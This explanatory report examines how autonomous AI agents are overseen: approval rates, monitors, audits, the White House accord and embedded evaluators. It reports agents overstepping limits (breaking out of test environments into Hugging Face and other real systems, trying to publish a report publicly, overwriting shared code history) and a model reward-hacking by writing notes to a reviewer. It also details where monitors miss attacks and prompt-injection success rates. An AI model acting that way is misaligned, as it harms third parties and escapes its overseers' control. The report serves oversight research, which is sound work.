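# Independent outside checks on autonomous AI agents as human oversight recedes

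## What agents do alone, and what an outside check is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands) or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and stops, an agent runs in a loop: the model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, until it finishes or gets stuck. Businesses and consumers use agents to write software, match invoices, answer customers and book restaurants, and the companies that make agents run thousands of them to help build the next models. People now approve fewer of the steps than they did a year ago, and during 2026 several agents acted against the wishes of those running them. Researchers and companies therefore disagree about whether somebody who neither builds nor runs an agent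 should examine its behaviour, and how.

In this report, the developer is the company that trains the model an agent runs on, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The operator is the business or person that sets up and runs the agent. One company can be both, as when Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to write code for the company. Often a software vendor rents a model from a developer and sells a finished agent to operators.

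Systems can be agents to different degrees. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) start from the international standard, which defines an agent as any automatic system that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and works towards goals. They grade systems by how loosely people specify the objective, how directly the system affects the world, how far it pursues goals and how far ahead it plans. A purchasing agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps ranks high on all four. A program that scores a loan application for a human to decide on ranks low on all four, and an ordinary test of the model is enough to check it.

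### One task, step by step

Suppose an online shop's checkout applies a discount code twice. A programmer asks a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find and fix the fault. The agent searches the project's files, runs the shop's automated tests to reproduce the fault, and edits two files. When it runs the tests again, one fails, so it makes another edit. Then it uploads the change to the team's shared code store as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read line by line before they merge it into the live program.

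A person can oversee an agent's action before, during or after it happens. Human approval means consenting to an action beforehand. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). With supervision, the agent goes ahead while the programmer watches and can interrupt. With review afterwards, the programmer reads only the pull request, or merely notices that the checkout now works.

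These arrangements protect against different things. Approval can stop a harmful command before it runs, provided the person reads it. An interruption comes too late for a command that deletes a database in a second. Review afterwards is enough for actions people can undo, such as opening a pull request, but not for sending an email to a customer. The upload in the example is harmless if the code goes to the team's private store, but it leaks the code if it goes to a public one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), engineers at Nuro already rely on review alone for some jobs, leaving research agents running overnight and reading the finished pull requests in the morning.

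A monitor can also take the approver's place. It is software, often another AI model, that reads what an agent does and flags or stops it. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another setting. In that mode, a monitor examines each tool call (a single instruction from the model to a tool) and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

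### How far human involvement has fallen

The most detailed public figures on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The study also measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then shortened somewhat. Most turns were still short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

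Interruptions, by contrast, rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving to supervising as they gain trust. That is plausible, but the increase is weak evidence of safety oversight, because the most common recorded reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or a correction (32%) and that the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The interruption rate also doesn't show whether anyone was watching the 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt.

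Anthropic's later figures describe settings, so they do not continue the February series. The company reports that by summer 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule approving some commands in advance. Users approved 97% of the remaining prompts, so an approval does not necessarily mean that someone checked the action. These habits matter more as use grows, and Anthropic reports that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool.

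To look beyond coding, the February study sampled 998,481 tool calls from businesses that build on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers could not read the underlying data to correct its classifications. The analysis also covered single calls without the sequence around them. The true level of oversight could be higher, because a business may have staff who review the results later, or lower, because a supervisor may have clicked without reading. All the calls came from one developer's customers.

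AI developers give agents more freedom inside their own companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people and monitors oversee the agents, and how computing power is used. 杨 summarised the results in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. AI "led" about 26% of the measured research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that AI did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. None of the work had reached full autonomy. About 30,000 agents ran at once. Monitors blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. This low rate could equally mean that the agents behaved well or that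 the monitors missed errors, so it can't be used as an error rate.

About 74% of the work was below the level at which AI leads, so people were still close to most of it. But 杨 adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks. These levels describe how people and AI divide the labour, so they don't measure how carefully anyone read a result before the company used it.

All of these describe what people let agents do. The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against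 human time. The chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer.

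This is a measure of task difficulty, as METR stresses, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a human would. The human in the comparison is a capable newcomer who lacks context, such as a freelancer in the first week, and the tasks are self-contained with a clear test of success. Models do worse on messier work. In the November update, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

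Re-analyses support the trend in time horizons more than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The discrepancy between benchmark and workplace is larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google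 report for their own research work at 80% success. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

The horizon still matters for oversight because a colleague can't quickly verify a change that would have taken an expert three days. It also suggests that human involvement could fall further without any new model. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours when even the longest turns in Claude Code ran about 42 minutes, and concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. As the company says, the two numbers are in different units, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some of the remaining human involvement therefore comes from habit and default settings, and a vendor can change the defaults in one update.

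Every measure so far requires running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead proposes scoring the orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools and manages the loop. An examiner with that code could estimate what the design permits before the agent runs, but not what users will later allow.

### Who checks, and what question a check answers

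Developers check their own agents by testing models before release and running monitors on them afterwards. Operators also check agents by choosing which tools they may use, deciding who approves what, and reading the log, the stored record of an agent's actions, tool calls and messages. An outside check is any examination of an agent's behaviour by a party that neither builds nor runs it. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default, it had two outside parties test the monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic misbehaviour, and Trajectory Labs tested it against hijacking attempts.

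Checks can also be outside to different degrees, which Ghanem and Al-Bander grade from 0 to 3 by who controls the checker. At grade 0, a team reviews itself. At grade 1, a second team under the same management does the review. At grade 2, the checker is a separate organisation paid by the company it examines. At grade 3, somebody else appoints and pays the checker, who has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today are grade 2 because the examined company pays for them. Ghanem and Al-Bander also add a condition that older professions never needed, which is that the checker should not rely on an AI model from the same family as the agent. The two may share blind spots, however separate the organisations are.

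People use "audit", "evaluation" and "certification" loosely for all such work, though each answers its own question.

| Kind of check | The question it answers | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can this model or agent do, or what does it tend to do, on these tests? | The tested version under the test's conditions |
| Audit | Are the company's claims true, and do its practices meet stated criteria? | The claims and practices in scope, with a reasoned conclusion |
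| Certification | Did this product or company meet a published standard? | The date of assessment, or a stated period |
| Continuous monitoring | Is the agent doing something now that needs stopping or a closer look? | Whatever the monitor can see while it runs |
| Incident investigation | What happened in this case, and why? | One event, as far as the evidence reaches |

A single organisation may do several of these. METR measures time horizons, which is evaluation, and has attacked the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic to see what they miss. It has also assessed a whole company and investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Unlike the other work, the investigation needed a log, because nobody can reconstruct an event without one. If the log itself is in doubt, attestation can help. Attestation is cryptographic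 proof, usually rooted in hardware, that a record came from a particular program and that nobody altered it.

All of these answers except the investigator's hold only for a limited time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model, the software around it and the settings. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, with automated monitoring to detect the change. Unlike auto mode's continuous monitoring, this kind checks for changes that would void an earlier conclusion, and an outsider could run it.

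### Checking a model, a product or a company

What a check covers causes as much confusion as what kind of check it is. A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, shows how far a model and a product can differ. The testers used prompt injection, hiding instructions in web pages and other material that an agent would read, to try to make the agent leak data or commit fraud. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. For the same model and agent with automatic review switched on, the figure was 5.83%. A buyer who saw only one of those figures and didn't know the setting could misjudge the risk by a factor of about three.

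Even in this test, the agents differed somewhat from the products that customers run. The testers connected both companies' agents to the web through their own browser link, so the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions were not tested, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as measuring the underlying models. OpenAI had also released a new version of its review feature by the time the results came out. Conversely, evaluations that are taken as tests of a model alone also depend on the software around it. METR has to run each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and calls it repeatedly, and it chooses and adjusts that scaffold for the test. An operator who gives the same model other tools, wider permissions and access to a payment account is running a different agent.

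A developer's models do much of their work where no customer sees them. Agents run inside the company before release, with access to its code and computing clusters, so a check of the finished product comes too late and doesn't examine this internal use. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing, which concerns the most capable systems, around the developer as a whole. Outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging an organisation by one component alone. A model can pass its tests even if the company protects it poorly against theft or managers overrule the people who found a fault.

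METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed a company, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which depends on staff, computing power and working methods as well as on the model. Anthropic held a redaction right, a contractual power to remove passages before publication, and used it on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there had been redactions. Anthropic has also said it will take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

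Such access does not extend to the customer's setup. A clinic that buys an appointment agent could read a favourable evaluation of the model and a favourable audit of its developer, and still have given the agent unrestricted access to its patient records. Somebody would have to examine the agent as the clinic has set it up to discover this.

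## The case for leaving checks to developers and users

The clinic could examine its own appointment agent. Its staff know which patient records the agent needs, they can read the log without asking anyone, and they can cut off the agent's access as soon as something looks wrong. An outside examiner would first have to learn how the clinic works, and would see confidential records while doing so. The same reasoning applies to developers. On this view, the people who build and run agents should check them, and outside checks don't need to be mandatory.

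The strongest argument for leaving checks to developers and users is their knowledge of the system. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when no one had mentioned a reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to fool the process that scores it instead of doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a version without this behavior. An evaluator testing the finished model might also have noticed the notes, but fixing the problem at that stage would have taken far more than three days.

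Developers and operators can act within minutes because they hold the controls. They also suffer when an agent fails. If an agent deletes a live database, the operator loses its data and the developer may lose the operator as a customer. And if they do the checking themselves, they don't have to show outsiders their unreleased models, their customers' data or the details of their defences.

Outside testing also carries its own danger. Evaluators who measure hacking ability work with models whose safeguards the developer has reduced, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do. In three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with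 reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation and to run a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. More outside testers would mean more places where such a mistake can happen. Anthropic shares the blame, though, since it admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

The argument that developers and users will check agents to avoid losses is weaker. The systems that Claude entered belonged to other organisations, which had no say in how anyone tested the models. An operator harmed by its own agent has a strong reason to prevent a repeat, but when the agent harms others, the operator's only motives are to protect its reputation and avoid paying any damages a court might award.

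### How developers stop their own agents

OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, in which small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. When a detector picks up something worrying, it passes the case to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

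OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the flag is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the run to continue. But an agent could keep going for an hour after the concern surfaces if both time limits ran out.

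Anthropic's monitor for test environments blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It can respond this abruptly because it looks for a narrow set of behaviours, mainly attempts to probe or escape the test environment and unexpected internet access, and a false alarm only means repeating a test.

Both companies have put substantial resources into this work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models,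 for roughly a month, and flagged over 10% of them for faults. These measures are the best evidence that self-checking can work, because two fierce competitors slowed their own research without a regulator ordering them to. Anthropic's freeze came before the summer's incidents, so it wasn't a response to bad publicity about them.

The same accounts show where self-checking fell short. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and left some training and other runs with tools unmonitored. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It searched for its July incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty training environments in use longer. Both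 companies knew their systems well and still misjudged where trouble would come from. They have since widened their coverage, but neither account includes a figure for how much the new monitors miss.

### The White House accord

The main official expression of this view is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed with six technology executives on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Five of the executives came from AI developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth, Jensen Huang, runs the chip maker Nvidia. The executives start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent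 tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company takes four steps:

1. It runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
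2. It empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It partners with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. It designates an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

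The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text allows that lawmakers might one day turn the steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise, and he compared the document to a constitution (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

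Those involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, which includes better safety methods. This is a fair point in the accord's favour, because developers were still redesigning their monitors in August, and a detailed rule written in June could have locked in the old ones.

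Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected that the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions developers make while racing each other. Pascal wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. Anthropic had conceded part of this in its August account, a month before it signed the accord. It said that a company can decide alone to slow its own work, but that slowing the whole field needs coordination between government and industry that others can verify. The accord could help a little by committing rivals to the same steps. But Deutscher notes that the companies were already taking several of those steps, so on those points signing changed little.

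Even this accord, the high point of official support for self-policing, includes an outside auditor. Six of the industry's most powerful executives accepted in principle that an internal team's assurance is not enough. But under the step's wording, the auditor assesses only whether controls work "as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as it designed them. The wording also doesn't specify who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see or whether anyone may publish the findings. A company could satisfy it by choosing and paying its own auditor, an arrangement that is grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence. The accord covers only the makers of frontier models, so it doesn't apply to the clinic or the vendor that sold the clinic its agent.

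### Keeping people's approval

Some researchers would also keep the check inside the organisation, but insist that a person perform it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues set out this position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the greater the risks to people. Many modern agents respond to new situations with actions that nobody defined in advance, so no designer can list all the dangerous ones. A person with the power to refuse can stop a mistake that nobody foresaw, and somebody identifiable remains responsible for the decision. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) supports the same position.

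Mitchell and colleagues oppose a narrower class of systems than their title suggests. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent that can write any code inside a sealed environment would still count as semi-autonomous, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They add that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the nature of the human involvement. Their argument therefore doesn't settle how many actions a person should approve, and much of it depends on whether approval works.

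Some figures from Anthropic appear to count against the claim that more autonomy means more risk. According to a summary of the company's February study on the website jc-aiwiki, human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The study also found that risk and autonomy were largely independent across groups of tool calls. But success rates don't measure safety. And if people already give agents less autonomy on dangerous work, risk and autonomy would look unrelated even if loosening control over any one task made it riskier.

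Claude Code users were already accepting 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, not far below the later 97%. On their own, these rates are weak evidence of whether people read the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too. Finding out requires planting a dangerous prompt and checking whether users reject it.

Anthropic ran a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

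The testers seem to have shown two separate weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it, and review fatigue is the loss of attention after many similar decisions. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain the fall, but it can hardly explain why they approved more than four in five near the start.

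In the study, adding a person to catch what the monitor missed would have helped only slightly. The monitor let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused just 6 of those. Using both together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These numbers probably exaggerate how badly people do when it matters. The testers had no stake in the code, and a programmer about to wipe a colleague's work may check more carefully than a paid participant. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, and fewer approvals are a selling point. Its data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two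 groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

People do push back on bigger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste or efficiency, but they at least show that somebody read the plan. But an approved plan can't cover what an agent improvises later. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, until the monitor stopped it. Nobody could have refused that step when reviewing the plan, because no sensible plan would have included it.

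Human attention also runs short as the number of agents grows. A hypothetical company with 20 agents that each take 500 actions a day would have 10,000 actions to review. At 15 seconds each, that is about 42 hours of review a day, slightly more than five people could do in eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would also reach the fiftieth prompt in under 13 minutes, and by the fiftieth prompt Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August made a similar complaint, with businesses expected to deploy agents by the thousands.

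### Approving only the risky actions

Defenders of human approval can reply that nobody needs to review all 10,000 actions. In Anthropic's February sample, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, the illustrative company would have 80 such actions a day, and one person could spend five minutes on each and finish in under seven hours. Reviewers would see fewer prompts and have a reason to take each one seriously. Approval can therefore still work as a check, provided that something first sorts the actions correctly.

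Claude Code's auto mode is an example of this sorting, although it normally blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way instead of asking a person. Anthropic automatically allows file reads and searches, because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, because people can review and undo them. Most other actions go to the monitor, where a fast filter errs on the side of blocking and a slower model then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

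The second stage greatly reduces false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. In the illustrative company, the second stage would cut needless interruptions from about 850 a day to about 40. Anthropic also tested 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the full system could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

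In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user could have corrected this in a few seconds, but nobody asked because the monitor had sorted the action as approved. Sorting can therefore fail in the cases where human approval would be most useful.

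The monitor also works with limited information, partly on purpose. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, to keep out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. Without those results, if an agent tries to delete a particular job on a computing cluster, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

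Much of the remaining work falls to the operator. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the monitor lacks information about the user's environment. By default, only the project the user is working in counts as trusted, and the operator has to list any other storage, services and websites that are internal. For the clinic's agent, sending a patient's details to the laboratory that runs its blood tests would be routine, but sending them almost anywhere else would be a breach. A monitor can distinguish the two only if somebody at the clinic has given it the laboratory's address.

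The operator will also find it hard to tell how well the sorting works. People notice a wrongly blocked action because it interrupts their work, but a dangerous action that gets through raises no alert and won't appear in a count of blocked actions. To measure the misses, someone has to plant dangerous actions and see how many the monitor catches. Apollo Research did this for Anthropic, partly with attacks that the company never saw. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the monitor. To get such a figure for its own agent, the clinic would have to plant the actions itself or find somebody who could.

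## The case for independent evaluators inside AI companies

Suppose the clinic relied on Anthropic's published figures about its monitor. To decide whether a 7% miss rate against Apollo Research's attacks is low enough for patient records, the clinic would need to know which attacks got through and how much they resemble what its own agent does. Anthropic can't publish those attacks without giving criminals something to copy. Even if it did, the clinic's staff probably couldn't tell a serious weakness from a trivial one.

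Brundage and colleagues base their case for auditing on the same two difficulties. Many of the facts that bear on safety are confidential, often for good reason, and many need an expert to interpret. Publishing more therefore can't settle whether to trust a developer. People also shouldn't simply accept the developer's own verdict, since companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to see the confidential material, judge it and publish conclusions that other people can rely on.

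Companies already share secrets on such terms with financial auditors, prospective buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who try to break into a client's systems to find weak points. This is good evidence that outsiders can handle confidential material safely, but weaker evidence that they will reach a reliable verdict on an AI developer. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but no agreed rule exists for how many attacks a monitor may miss.

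Most outside assessments of AI use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When a developer offers more access, it usually negotiates a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes. Readers can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of an audit's conclusion depends on what the auditors saw and what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues use this distinction to grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

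At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides, and their conclusions mainly concern the properties of one system. The best current practice is at this level. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for every frontier developer, meaning any developer whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

AAL-2 auditors see more non-public information than AAL-1 auditors, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. An AAL-1 auditor might report that a monitor caught most of the planted attacks in a test. An AAL-2 auditor could also find out whether the monitor covers every place where agents run and whether anyone acts on its alerts. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

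At AAL-3, auditors rely on still fewer assumptions when they examine the company's systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they take so little on trust that they can rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor who reads a company's logs has to trust that the logs are complete, and an auditor who tests a model has to trust that it is the one the company uses. Ruling out deception would mean checking both independently, across data centres that run enormous numbers of tasks. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research into how to do this, and they want the leading companies to pilot AAL-3 before AAL-4.

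A determined company could therefore still deceive an AAL-2 auditor, who is better placed to catch neglect and overconfidence than fraud. Catching neglect and overconfidence would still be useful, because the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic described in August were of that kind. Training runs went unmonitored, and reviewers dismissed correct alerts.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

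Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the developer was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only that checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the break-in happened much earlier in development.

Apollo Research gives three limitations of testing models at the end of development. Some of the most serious risks may arise during internal use, when a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

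The argument about timing is sound, but it shows only that an evaluator has to be present earlier, which is less than Apollo Research's title suggests. An evaluator who was present might still have missed the danger, and OpenAI's own staff, who had full access, did not stop the models in time. An outsider could, however, have given OpenAI a reason to look at the runs it had considered less risky and left unmonitored.

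A trial at Anthropic provides more direct evidence. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The paper's benchmark for an evaluator's access is the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers.

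Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power stations, banks, meat plants and drug factories. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to bring the same benefits to AI. An evaluator who finds something odd can ask staff about it in person or request another file, whereas an outsider would have to report it unresolved. If the terms of access are in place before an incident, the investigation can start at once.

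The second such engagement shows that working on site isn't enough without that preparation. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent evaluators to OpenAI for six days. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

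### What the evaluators would look for

In October 2026, METR proposed a procedure for assessing alignment. Evaluators first survey the record of misbehaviour in training, testing and internal use, then ask whether that record understates the risk.

The survey is the easier step because it mostly covers things the developer has noticed or could have noticed, while the other step concerns what nobody recorded. A clean record, like a low count of blocked actions, is ambiguous. It could mean that the model behaved well, but it could also mean that no monitor was running or that the model recognised the tests.

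OpenAI has since agreed to an assessment along these lines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from different points in the run, sample rollouts (complete records of the model attempting a task), and read the monitoring records. Within the chosen run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can design experiments to draw out bad behaviour.

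METR can use the monitoring records to see what OpenAI noticed, and may find problems OpenAI missed in the rollouts that no monitor flagged. With the checkpoints, METR can test the model in new situations and find out roughly when in training a bad behavior appeared.

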